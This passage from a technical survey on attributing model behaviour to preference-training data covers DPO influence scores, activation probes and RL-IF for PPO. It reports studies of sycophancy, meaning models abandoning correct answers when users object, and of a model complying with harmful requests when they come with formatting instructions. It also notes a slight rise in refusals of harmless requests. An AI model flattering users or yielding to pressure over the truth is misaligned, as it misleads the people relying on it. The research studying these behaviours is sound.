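where $R$ is the reward model's score. This has the same form as the DPO loss, with a difference in scores in place of the margin, but its gradient concerns the reward model's parameters. The result estimates how a pair changed the scores that the reward model would give to the policy's responses. It leaves out how the policy reacted to those scores during training.

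Li and colleagues justify the method by noting that all these losses are convex. However, the influence function requires a loss that is convex in the neural network's parameters, and these are convex only in the margin or the difference in scores. The evidence for the influence scores is also limited. The influence scores broadly matched the observed changes in the models, and examples that Li and colleagues had picked out as harmful mostly received the scores they expected, but Li and colleagues did not retrain any model without the examples.

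In PPO, a preference pair affects the policy through the reward model, so even a perfect influence score for the reward model would cover only the first step. A pair that raises the reward for flattering answers has no effect on the policy if the policy never samples a flattering answer.

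## Does removing the flagged preference pairs remove the behaviour?

Li and colleagues left out the retraining test. For DPO on a fixed dataset, an investigator would score every preference pair for its contribution to a behaviour, remove the highest-scoring pairs or swap their labels, repeat DPO from the same starting checkpoint, and measure the behaviour again. Another run, with the same number of pairs removed at random, would show how much of any change comes from training on less data.

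### Harmful requests with formatting instructions

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran this test on a behaviour that nobody had planted. During DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with harmful requests if they came with an instruction about format or style. For example, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both before and after DPO. When the request also specified "no more than 50 words", the model still refused every time before DPO, but complied in 95% of its responses after DPO. They measured the behaviour on 120 prompts of this kind from real users, with 100 responses to each, and used another language model to judge whether the responses were harmful.

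To find the pairs responsible, they compared *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They started with 8,000 generated prompts and kept the 150 that drew a harmful response only from the post-DPO model, and only with the formatting instruction. For each prompt, they ran the old refusal and the new harmful response through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each response's tokens, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful response's. The mean of these 150 differences is a vector $b$ that represents the change in behaviour. Adding $b$ to the pre-DPO model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction.

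They represented each preference pair in the same way, by subtracting the average activations of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{u_z\cdot b}{\lVert u_z\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}, \qquad u_z = \bar a(x,y_w) - \bar a(x,y_l)$$

This score needs no gradients, but it is related to the influence function. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive a similar score for supervised fine-tuning. They take the activation along some direction $v$ as the attribution target. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, the estimated effect of deleting $z$ is

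$$\frac{1}{n}\,v^\top J_{\text{test}}\,H^{-1} J_z^\top\, \nabla_a L(z).$$

Replacing $H$, and then the product $J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top$, with the identity matrix leaves $\frac{1}{n}v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$. Training moves the activations against this gradient, towards those of the training response. Kowal and colleagues therefore score an example by subtracting the activations of the model's own response from those of the training response and measuring the difference along $v$. Deleting an example with a higher score should lower the target more. Xiao and Aranguri instead compare the chosen response with the rejected one.

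The second replacement relies on the strong assumption that a change in activations on a training example carries over unchanged to the test prompt. The score can therefore find pairs whose two responses differ in the same way as the behaviour does, but it can miss pairs that affect the behaviour in other ways.

In this case, the responsible pairs did resemble the behaviour. The highest-ranked pairs contained harmful or sexually explicit requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse, so the dataset contained some examples that pushed the model towards complying and others that pushed it towards refusing.

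Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the 378,000 in the dataset, reduced the rate of harmful responses by 63%. Swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. Swapping should have a larger effect because it reverses each pair's gradient instead of only removing it. Removing the pairs had no noticeable effect on tests of mathematics and instruction following, while swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both methods made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

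Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In one, a language model judged how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The other, a gradient method called LESS, scored each pair by how well its gradient matched those of 150 validation pairs with a harmful chosen response. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs, but the probe achieved the largest reduction in the behaviour overall.

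The probe was also the cheapest to run. Scoring the dataset cost about \$30 with the probe, \$320 with the gradient method and \$500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which required generating and scoring about 3.2 million responses. The probe and the gradient method both needed these prompts, but the judge did not.

The largest reduction in the behaviour, 84%, came from removing data according to which model wrote it. Twenty language models had written the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair with a response from any of the four models most associated with the behaviour. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, so part of the larger reduction may come from the amount of data removed.

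### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same method failed on a different behaviour in the next generation of the model. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The *sycophantic agreement rate* is the share of these conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 12% to 32% during DPO.

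Blank and colleagues built a vector for this change, ranked the pairs in Dolci, the DPO dataset for OLMo 3, and removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, but the rate did not fall. Their vector differed slightly from Xiao and Aranguri's because they took the activations for the new answers from the model after DPO instead of running both sets of answers through the earlier model. Their vector therefore also includes changes in how the model represents text.

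This difference doesn't seem to explain the failure. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a vector using only the model from before DPO. When they used it to remove 30,000 pairs, the drop in sycophancy was statistically significant but small.

Dolci may contain few pairs that teach the behaviour, leaving little for a ranking to find. Only 4% of its pairs are conversations with several turns. Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and the chosen response never gives in to a false objection in any of them. They also had a language model judge every pair, and it found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two responses accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. If the model had simply learned whether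 to agree from the pairs in which a response agrees, it should have become less willing to accept false claims.

### The models that wrote the pairs

About half of Dolci comes from a recipe called *delta learning*, in which a strong model (Qwen3-32B for OLMo 3) writes every chosen response and a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B) writes every rejected response. DPO on this half alone made the model more sycophantic than DPO on the full dataset did.

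Suppose that model $C$ writes all the chosen responses and model $R$ all the rejected ones. Given two responses to the same prompt, one from each model, the probability that $C$ wrote $y_1$ is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. DPO on such pairs therefore favours whatever $C$ writes more often than $R$, even if both write it rarely. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues approximate this reward by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which $C$ and $R$ agree sycophantically.

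They tested the idea by generating new responses to the same prompts with different pairs of models and training 15 versions of OLMo 3. The log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of these runs. The model's sycophancy rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Writer of chosen responses (rate) | Writer of rejected responses (rate) | Log-ratio | Rate after DPO |
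|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 0.7 | 29.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

When the original two models wrote the responses, the trained model became almost three times as sycophantic as the model that wrote the chosen ones, so it can't simply have copied that model. When Blank and colleagues used only the chosen responses, for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the sycophancy rate rose only to 21.3%. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses raised it at least as much as DPO did.

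Swapping which model wrote the preferred and rejected answers reduced the rate to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues give the original rate as 35% in their main text and 38.1% in their detailed results, but the drop is large either way. The swap also trained the model to prefer a weak model's answers, which lowered its accuracy on the full set of questions from 57.7% to 39.3%.

So the difference in ability between the writers may matter more than the difference in sycophancy. Among the Qwen models in the table, the largest is also the most sycophantic. The OLMo 2 models help to separate the two explanations because the smaller model is more sycophantic. Choosing the smaller model's responses produced the more sycophantic result, 17.9% compared with 11.9%, as the log-ratio predicts. This is only one pair of models, and the effect is modest.

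The formula also describes the reward only on the prompts in the dataset, almost none of which contain a user's objection. Something the model learned from ordinary prompts must have carried over to conversations with objections, and the log-ratio doesn't show how.

Fel and colleagues give further evidence that the behaviour comes from something the pairs have in common. They kept the preference data unchanged but added a penalty during DPO whenever the margin between the chosen and rejected responses depended on the model's internal direction for sycophancy. The model kept most of the benefits of DPO, and its sycophancy stayed near its pre-DPO level. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Because the penalty applies to every pair, nobody has to identify the responsible ones.

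### One dataset, two kinds of cause

A dataset can teach a model some behaviours that come from identifiable examples and others that don't. Goodfire trained other base models on Dolci and traced their weaker resistance to harmful requests to pairs that used a fictional setting to excuse an unsafe answer. A model trained on the corrected dataset again refused harmful requests. Ai2, which develops OLMo, notes that Goodfire could trace this because Ai2 publishes the individual chosen and rejected responses.

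Goodfire's technical paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also shows that the combined effect of many pairs can be predictable. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used features of a model's activations to measure how the chosen responses in Dolci differed from the rejected ones. These differences predicted how the model's own responses changed after DPO, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 for features across the dataset and 0.58 for features on particular kinds of prompt. The predictions are for the effect of the whole dataset and don't establish how much any one pair contributes.

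Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to increase sycophancy, but found roughly no change overall. Sycophancy rose only in narrow contexts, such as replies to pseudo-profound questions about physics. The base model probably doesn't explain why Blank and colleagues got a different result, because they also trained a Llama-based model on Dolci, and its sycophantic agreement rate rose from 11.4% to 28.6%. More likely, the two groups measured different things.

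### Does preference training cause sycophancy at all?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, seem to contradict Blank and colleagues. They measured sycophancy on three benchmarks at each stage of training in three open models: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning.

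Both groups studied OLMo 3 7B, so their results can go side by side:

| Measure of sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects without naming another (Blank) | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user names a wrong one (Blank) | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Gives up a correct mathematical or medical answer after a rebuttal (Yang) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
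| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (Yang) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice (Yang) | 83.9% | 87.9% |

All three of Yang and colleagues' measures rose only slightly during DPO, but they started high, which left less room for a large increase. One of Blank and colleagues' own tests left almost no room for an increase, because even before DPO the model gave in almost every time the user named a specific wrong answer. Their large increase appears only with objections that the model usually resisted before DPO.

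The results for Tülu 3 also agree where the measures are similar. Blank and colleagues found that its sycophantic agreement rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO, and Yang and colleagues found that its rate of giving in to rebuttals fell from 50.9% to 45.1%. Many models wrote the responses in Tülu 3's preference pairs, and a GPT model selected the chosen ones. When Blank and colleagues replaced these responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the sycophantic agreement rate to 27.0%. Whether preference training increases sycophancy therefore depends on both the pairs and the measure.

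The two studies also address different causal questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is probably a larger source of sycophancy in OLMo 3 than DPO, because it uses about 17 times as many examples and examples from the two stages align with an internal direction for sycophancy to a similar degree. They acknowledge that this alignment doesn't prove causation. Unlike them, Blank and colleagues retrained on altered data. Their reversal of the writers shows that the DPO pairs can strongly affect one form of sycophancy, but not that DPO is the main source of sycophancy in general.

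### When the examples can replace one another

Like sycophancy, most of the habits that Rosser and Lee tried to filter out of supervised fine-tuning data survived, even when they removed a quarter of the examples. Their experiment used a different loss and a different form of data from DPO. It was also smaller, with a small adapter on OLMo 3 7B and a 1% sample of the usual data.

Rosser and Lee's other experiments suggest why filtering failed. Training only on coding problems still produced all the habits, although some were weaker. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not make the model use bold text less often. They suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any conversation data would bring them out. If so, the removed examples did contribute to the habits, but the remaining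 examples could produce them on their own.

Refusal was the main exception. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusal, filtering reduced it, and adding the flagged examples to the coding data brought it back. Xiao and Aranguri's success also involved refusal. A dataset can contain explicit examples of a model refusing or complying, and coding problems do not seem to substitute for them.

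Filtering also works when researchers plant the cause themselves. In a test with false facts in *DATE-LM* (2025), removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retraining made the model repeat the errors less often. Rosser and Lee trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples ranked highest by a language-model judge reduced this to zero, and removing those ranked highest by a probe reduced it to 2.7%. Random removal reduced it to 13.9%, and a scalable form of the influence function did only slightly better, at 12.2%. These tests show that a method can find a cause confined to one part of the data, which is much easier than finding the cause of a habit that most of the data supports.

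Removing the highest-scoring examples may not remove a behaviour, even if the scores are accurate, when too many other examples have the same effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They averaged each test over 12 training runs. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate only to 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it.

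The scores were still informative. Paulo and colleagues found that training on the highest-scoring tenth of the data gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, while training on the lowest-scoring tenth gave a rate about 20 points below. But even a random 5% of the examples produced as much misalignment as the full dataset. A ranking can therefore be broadly correct even if removing its top fifth leaves most of the behaviour in place.

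### A well-defined effect too small to measure

Blank and colleagues also trained OLMo 3 on random subsets of the delta learning pairs, which allows a rough estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

| Pairs used for DPO | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The last 25,000 pairs raised the rate by 1.9 percentage points, an average of about 0.00008 points per pair. Deleting one typical pair from the largest run should therefore lower the expected rate by about that much. This effect is well defined but too small to observe. The evaluation uses 11,000 conversations, so a single changed answer shifts the rate by 0.009 points, more than a hundred times as much. Differences between training runs would add noise.

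Adding up the individual effects also gives the wrong total. One hundred thousand deletions at 0.00008 points each come to about 8 points, but the pairs together raised the rate by 20.5. The sum is too small because each pair is deleted while all the others remain, as in the earlier example of ten identical preference pairs. These figures are approximate because each rate has a margin of error of almost one point and a smaller subset also means fewer training updates.

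The subset results also help explain why removing 60,000 pairs from Dolci failed. About 200,000 pairs remained, and 75,000 delta learning pairs are enough to produce nearly all of the increase. The linear datamodeling score would be of little use here too, because random subsets of the same size would contain about the same mixture of pairs. The differences between the retrained models would be mostly noise, so even perfect attribution scores could get a low correlation.

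A larger unit of attribution can make the effect measurable. No single pair has a detectable influence on sycophancy, but swapping the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses changes the sycophancy rate by more than 30 points. In such a case, it is useful for a developer to attribute the behaviour to the models or recipes that produced the data. Retraining can measure their effect even when it can't rank the individual pairs.

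## How much does a rollout matter through the later data it changes?

In DPO on a fixed dataset, a pair affects training only through later parameter updates, though its effect may be too small to measure. A rollout in on-policy training also changes the policy that collects the next buffer. Hu and colleagues considered this effect hard to quantify because a gradient can't pass through random sampling. They therefore scored each record only within the round that used it, and acknowledged that these scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

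In October 2026, Liu and colleagues, including four of the same researchers, introduced RL-IF, a method that avoids this obstacle. A random draw has no gradient, but the probability of each outcome does, so RL-IF uses those probabilities to follow a record's influence across several rounds. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the group found records that looked harmful within one round but helped the agent in the long run. Local scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

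### The effect to estimate

The unit in RL-IF is one use of a record $z$ in one minibatch. Removing that use means leaving its gradient out of the update, without giving the other records extra weight, and then continuing training while the changed policy collects all the later buffers. As before, the effect is the target's final value in the changed run minus its final value in the original run.

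Liu and colleagues use a target that stands in for the expected return:

$$f(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The average is over rollouts from the original run's final policy, and these rollouts and their estimated advantages $\hat A$ stay fixed. The target $f$ falls when the policy gives more probability to actions with positive advantages, so it behaves like a loss, and a negative effect means that removing the record would have helped. With exact advantages, a small change in the parameters changes $f$ by about as much as it changes the expected return, in the opposite direction.

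### Following a small change through later rounds

Each update moves the parameters against the average gradient of the $b$ records in a minibatch, with step size $\eta$. Leaving out $z$ therefore displaces the parameters by

$$\delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta,z),$$

where $\ell$ is the PPO loss. Every later update starts from slightly different parameters, so the algorithm computes its gradients at a different point. From the next round on, it also computes them on data from a different policy.

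To separate these two effects, treat an update as a function of the current parameters $\theta$ and the parameters $\phi$ of the policy that collected the buffer:

$$F(\theta,\phi) = \theta - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\phi}\big[\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\big]$$

Here $P_\phi(x)$ is the probability that the policy collects record $x$. Let $\delta_0$ be the displacement at the start of a round and $\delta_j$ the displacement after its $j$-th update. To first order,

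$$\delta_j = A_j\,\delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\delta_0, \qquad A_j = \frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}, \qquad B_j = \frac{\partial F}{\partial\phi}.$$

The matrix $A$ carries the optimization effect. Its formula is the familiar one from fixed data:

$$A_j = I - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla^2\ell(\theta,x)$$

The matrix $B$ carries the sampling effect. It requires the derivative of an average whose distribution depends on $\phi$. The identity behind the gradient of a robot's expected return also works here. For any function $g$ of a record,

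$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\phi}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\phi}\big[g(x)\,\nabla\log P_\phi(x)^\top\big].$$

Setting $g = \nabla\ell$ and replacing the average with the records in the minibatch gives

$$B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\,\nabla\log P_\phi(x)^\top.$$

The vector $\nabla\log P_\phi(x)$ is the *score* of the record. Its dot product with the displacement $\delta_0$ is the relative change in the record's probability. If the displacement makes a later record 1% more likely, $B$ adds 1% of that record's contribution to the update.

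Within the round that used $z$, the buffer is already full, so $B$ is zero. With a fixed dataset, the parameters don't affect which records arrive, so every score is zero and $B$ is zero throughout training. Only the product of the $A$ matrices remains, which is the SGD-influence formula.

For the two-armed policy from earlier, the expected values of $A$ and $B$ in round two are 0.713 and 0.106. Deleting the first sample moves $\theta$ by $-1$, so the estimated effect is $-0.82$, while the true average is $-0.89$. Liu and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough, the error of this first-order estimate falls with the square of the minibatch size, because one record in a large minibatch barely changes the parameters.

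### Scoring every record in one pass

Pushing a separate displacement through the rest of training for every record would take far too long. RL-IF works backwards instead. It begins at the end of training with the vector $u = \nabla f(\theta_T)$, where $\theta_T$ stands for the final parameters. This vector describes how the target responds to each parameter. At each update, going back in time, the algorithm

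1. scores every record in the minibatch by $\frac{\eta}{b}\,u\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$,
2. adds $B^\top u$ to a running total for the round, and
3. replaces $u$ with $A^\top u$.

When it reaches the start of the round, it adds the running total to $u$ and moves to the previous round. It adds the total only then because a record cannot change the buffer that contains that record.

The computer never has to store either matrix. Multiplying $u$ by $A$ takes one Hessian-vector product, as in Koh and Liang's method. For $B$, the product is

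$$B^\top u = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \big(\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\cdot u\big)\,\nabla\log P_\phi(x),$$

which needs only dot products and a weighted sum of scores. One backward pass therefore scores every use of every record, but the engineers must have saved the parameters and the minibatch for each update.

### Does the sampling effect compound?

In 2025, Hu and colleagues warned that errors from ignoring changes in later data "may compound exponentially over rounds". Liu and colleagues prove a bound that grows much more slowly. Let $\bar A_t$ be the product of the $A$ matrices in round $t$, and let $C_t$ be the corresponding matrix with the $B$ terms included. After $H$ later rounds,

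$$\Big\|\prod_t C_t - \prod_t \bar A_t\Big\| \;\le\; \big(e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1\big)\prod_t\|\bar A_t\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

During training, the constant $G$ limits the length of a gradient, $\Lambda$ limits the curvature of the loss, and $L$ limits the average squared length of a score. The proof also assumes that the step size shrinks every round. With $M$ updates per round, it is $\eta_0/(Mh)$ in the $h$-th later round, and $\eta_0\Lambda$ must be less than 1.

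The growth is slow because the steps shrink. In each round, sampling can add at most a fraction $\rho_h$ of the largest possible optimization effect, and over $H$ rounds these additions compound to at most $\prod_h(1+\rho_h) - 1$. When the steps shrink, $\rho_h$ is at most $\alpha/h$. Since $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1H$ is at most $1+\ln H$, the product is at most $e^\alpha H^\alpha$. If the steps stay the same size, $\rho$ does not shrink and the bound is $(1+\rho)^H - 1$, which grows exponentially with $H$.

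| Later rounds | Shrinking steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Shrinking steps, $\alpha = 1$ | Constant steps, $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 12.6 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 135 | 116 |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the sampling effect after five rounds is at most 30% of the largest possible optimization effect. With $\alpha = 1$, it could be more than twelve times as large, so the bound doesn't show that the sampling effect is small. A small $\alpha$ requires small gradients and scores as well as small steps, and Liu and colleagues don't report $\alpha$ for their experiments.

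Their experiments also used constant learning rates. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the learning rate was 0.0001 and the algorithm made 20 passes over each buffer, so each round had at least 20 updates. To match that learning rate in the first later round, $\eta_0$ would have to be at least 0.002. They measured a curvature of 2,400, so $\eta_0\Lambda$ would be at least 4.8, but the theorem requires it to be less than 1. The theorem therefore can't explain why the sampling effect looked small on Ant.

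The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The warning is that the effect may grow exponentially in general, and the general form of the newer bound also allows this. Neither paper measures how fast the effect grows in a real training run.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) independently derives the same split between replay and changes in later data. It also shows that a later round contributes to the gap between fixed-log replay and resampling only if the displacement survives until that round and changes which data the policy collects, and the different data leads to different final outcomes. If each update can stretch a displacement, the stretching factors multiply and the bound on this gap grows exponentially.

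For a policy that chooses between two arms, Rege finds that updates never enlarge a displacement if the learning rate $\eta$ is small and each arm keeps a probability of at least $c$. The upper bound on the gap after $n$ later rounds is then proportional to $n^2\eta^2$. As a fraction of the largest possible replay effect, this bound is $n^2\eta/(4c^2)$. With $c = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.01$, it is 16% for two later rounds but 400% for ten, so even under these favourable conditions, a small gap after two rounds doesn't guarantee a small gap after ten.

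With large steps, replay can give the wrong sign. Rege proves this for an algorithm that divides each reward by the probability of the chosen arm. Suppose both arms always give a reward of 1, the step size is 1.5, and the policy picks arm 1 half the time. The probability of arm 1 then rises to 95.3% if the policy picks arm 1 next, and falls to 4.7% if it picks arm 2.

Suppose we give an earlier success with arm 1 slightly less weight, so that the probability of arm 1 before this choice is 49%. If we replay either recorded choice, the final probability of arm 1 is about 0.1 percentage points higher than with the original weight, because picking arm 1 now causes a larger step and picking arm 2 a smaller one. But if the changed policy samples its own choice, the expected final probability falls by 0.8 points, because that policy is less likely to pick arm 1. From replay alone, we would conclude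 that the earlier success lowered the probability of arm 1, when it actually raised it.

### How well do the scores predict retraining?

Liu and colleagues tested RL-IF with and without $B$. On Ant and HalfCheetah, they ran PPO for two consecutive rounds, removed 100 random subsets of the training data, and compared the summed scores of each subset with the measured change in the target. On FrozenLake, they compared scores with the effects of single removals, again over a horizon of two. In all three tasks, the changed policy collected its own later data. The table gives the correlations with their standard errors:

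| Test | TracIn | RL-IF without $B$ | RL-IF with $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, subsets (rank correlation) | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.192 ± 0.033 |
| HalfCheetah, subsets (rank correlation) | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |
| FrozenLake, single removals (Pearson correlation) | 0.538 ± 0.165 | 0.461 ± 0.161 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, tracking the displacement through later updates worked better than TracIn, but including $B$ made almost no difference. Random scores had correlations slightly below zero.

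On FrozenLake, the full version of RL-IF had the highest average and the version without $B$ did worse than TracIn, but the errors are too large to establish this order. The two versions of RL-IF differ by 0.226, with a standard error of about 0.17 if their errors are independent. The two kinds of test also use different correlations and deletions, so the higher numbers on FrozenLake don't show that attribution works better there.

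A separate experiment kept the later rollouts fixed, which removes the sampling effect. RL-IF agreed closely with retraining over horizons of one to five rounds, and its accuracy declined slowly. TracIn did well for one round but failed over longer horizons. These results support RL-IF's calculation of the optimization effect, including over several rounds, but they can't show how much the sampling effect matters.

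Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization effect often dominates, and they leave out $B$ when they use the scores to filter training data. They caution that this effect may not dominate in every setting, and that it is not yet known when the sampling effect does.

### Curvature, step size and the choice of task

To explain why $B$ seemed to help on FrozenLake, Liu and colleagues measured the curvature $\Lambda$, the typical length of the scores $\sqrt{L}$, and the learning rate $\eta$ in each task. They combined these into a diagnostic ratio, where a higher value is meant to indicate a more important sampling effect:

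| Task | $\Lambda$ | $\sqrt{L}$ | $\eta$ | $\eta\sqrt{L}/\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0.0092 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 | 12.0 | 0.0001 | 0.000018 |
| Ant | 2,400 | 12.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |

The ratio is about 18,000 times higher on FrozenLake than on Ant. Most of that difference comes from dividing by the curvature, a step the theorem doesn't justify. In the formula for $\alpha$, higher curvature makes the bound on the sampling effect larger. Without the division, FrozenLake is still highest, but only by a factor of ten, at 0.012 compared with about 0.0012 for both of the other tasks.

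The learning rates are not directly comparable either. The training settings specify plain gradient descent for FrozenLake and Adam for Ant and HalfCheetah. Because Adam rescales each parameter's step, a learning rate of 0.0001 can move the parameters much further with Adam than with plain gradient descent.

The ratio also has no term for how much the final outcome depends on which data the policy collects, one of the three conditions in Rege's analysis. A policy could change its behaviour a great deal and still reach the same outcome if all the data it might collect had the same effect on training. With only three tasks, the diagnostic is a plausible explanation of these results but can't yet reliably predict when the sampling effect is safe to ignore.

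### Is the sampling effect really small?

The subset tests covered two rounds, so removing data in the first round could change only one later buffer. The tests therefore could not detect an effect that builds up over many rounds, as each changed policy collects data for the next. PPO runs usually last much longer, and Liu and colleagues trained for 500 rounds on Ant in their filtering experiments.

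The correlations on Ant and HalfCheetah are also only about 0.2, so the scores leave most of the variation in the measured effects unexplained. Some of that variation is noise between reruns, which even perfect scores could not predict. Some may arise because training uses Adam while RL-IF assumes plain gradient descent, a mismatch that Deng and colleagues found causes large errors even on fixed data.

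The results with and without $B$ were nearly identical, so the estimated sampling effect barely changed the ranking of the subsets. To measure the true sampling effect, one would retrain twice with the same deletions, once with the recorded later buffers and once with resampling, and compare the outcomes. Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of retraining, but in separate experiments.

Research on *meta-gradients* gives some idea of what can happen over longer runs. Meta-gradient methods tune the settings of a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, by differentiating through its updates. Changing the learning rate changes the policy and therefore the later data, so an exact gradient needs a term for the effect on that data. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) calls this term the sampling correction and notes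 that most algorithms leave it out.

Vuorio and colleagues trained policies on bandit problems with REINFORCE and tuned two learning rates, one for early training and one for late training. The learning rates converged to the best nearby values when the method corrected for the sampling effect, but moved away from them when it didn't. Ignoring the sampling effect can therefore give the wrong answer even in a very simple problem. However, a learning rate acts on every update, so its errors have more chances to add up than those from deleting one record.

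The correction made the estimates much noisier. Its variance grows with the number of updates and, unusually, with the batch size, because each later reward depends on every record the policy trained on before it. In a grid-world task, the correction seemed to help when Vuorio and colleagues differentiated through only a few updates, but learning became very slow when they differentiated through many. RL-IF avoids much of this noise by pairing each record's gradient only with that record's score. This pairing describes how the average update changes but leaves out interactions between the records drawn in a round.

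### What PPO's ratio already corrects

PPO adds another problem to the comparison, because the ratio in its loss already corrects for part of the sampling effect, as in fixed-log replay. The matrix $A$ therefore includes the effect of taking some actions more often and others less often.

Adding $B$ counts this effect twice. In a real rerun, the more likely action would appear more often in the buffer, but its stored probability, which the ratio divides by, would also be higher. Without clipping, these two changes cancel on average if the visited states and the advantages stay the same. RL-IF includes the change in frequency but not the change in the stored probability. If the two-armed policy used PPO's ratio, $A$ alone would equal the correct derivative, 0.818, and adding $B$ would raise the result to 0.924.

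The tests on Ant and HalfCheetah also penalized the policy for moving away from the one that collected the buffer. In a rerun, the changed policy would collect its own buffer, and the penalty would keep it near its own starting point. RL-IF measures the penalty from the recorded policy, so the penalty pulls the displacement towards zero, which it would not do in the rerun. The penalty was strongest on Ant, where its coefficient was 5, and absent on FrozenLake in the listed training settings. Because the penalty is part of the loss, it may account for some of the curvature measured on Ant.

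$A$ mainly leaves out the change in which states the policy visits and how a changed critic would estimate the advantages there. $B$ leaves these out as well.

### The states a policy no longer visits

The probability of collecting a state and action together is the probability of reaching the state times the probability of choosing the action there:

$$\nabla\log P_\phi(s,a) = \nabla\log d_\phi(s) + \nabla\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$$

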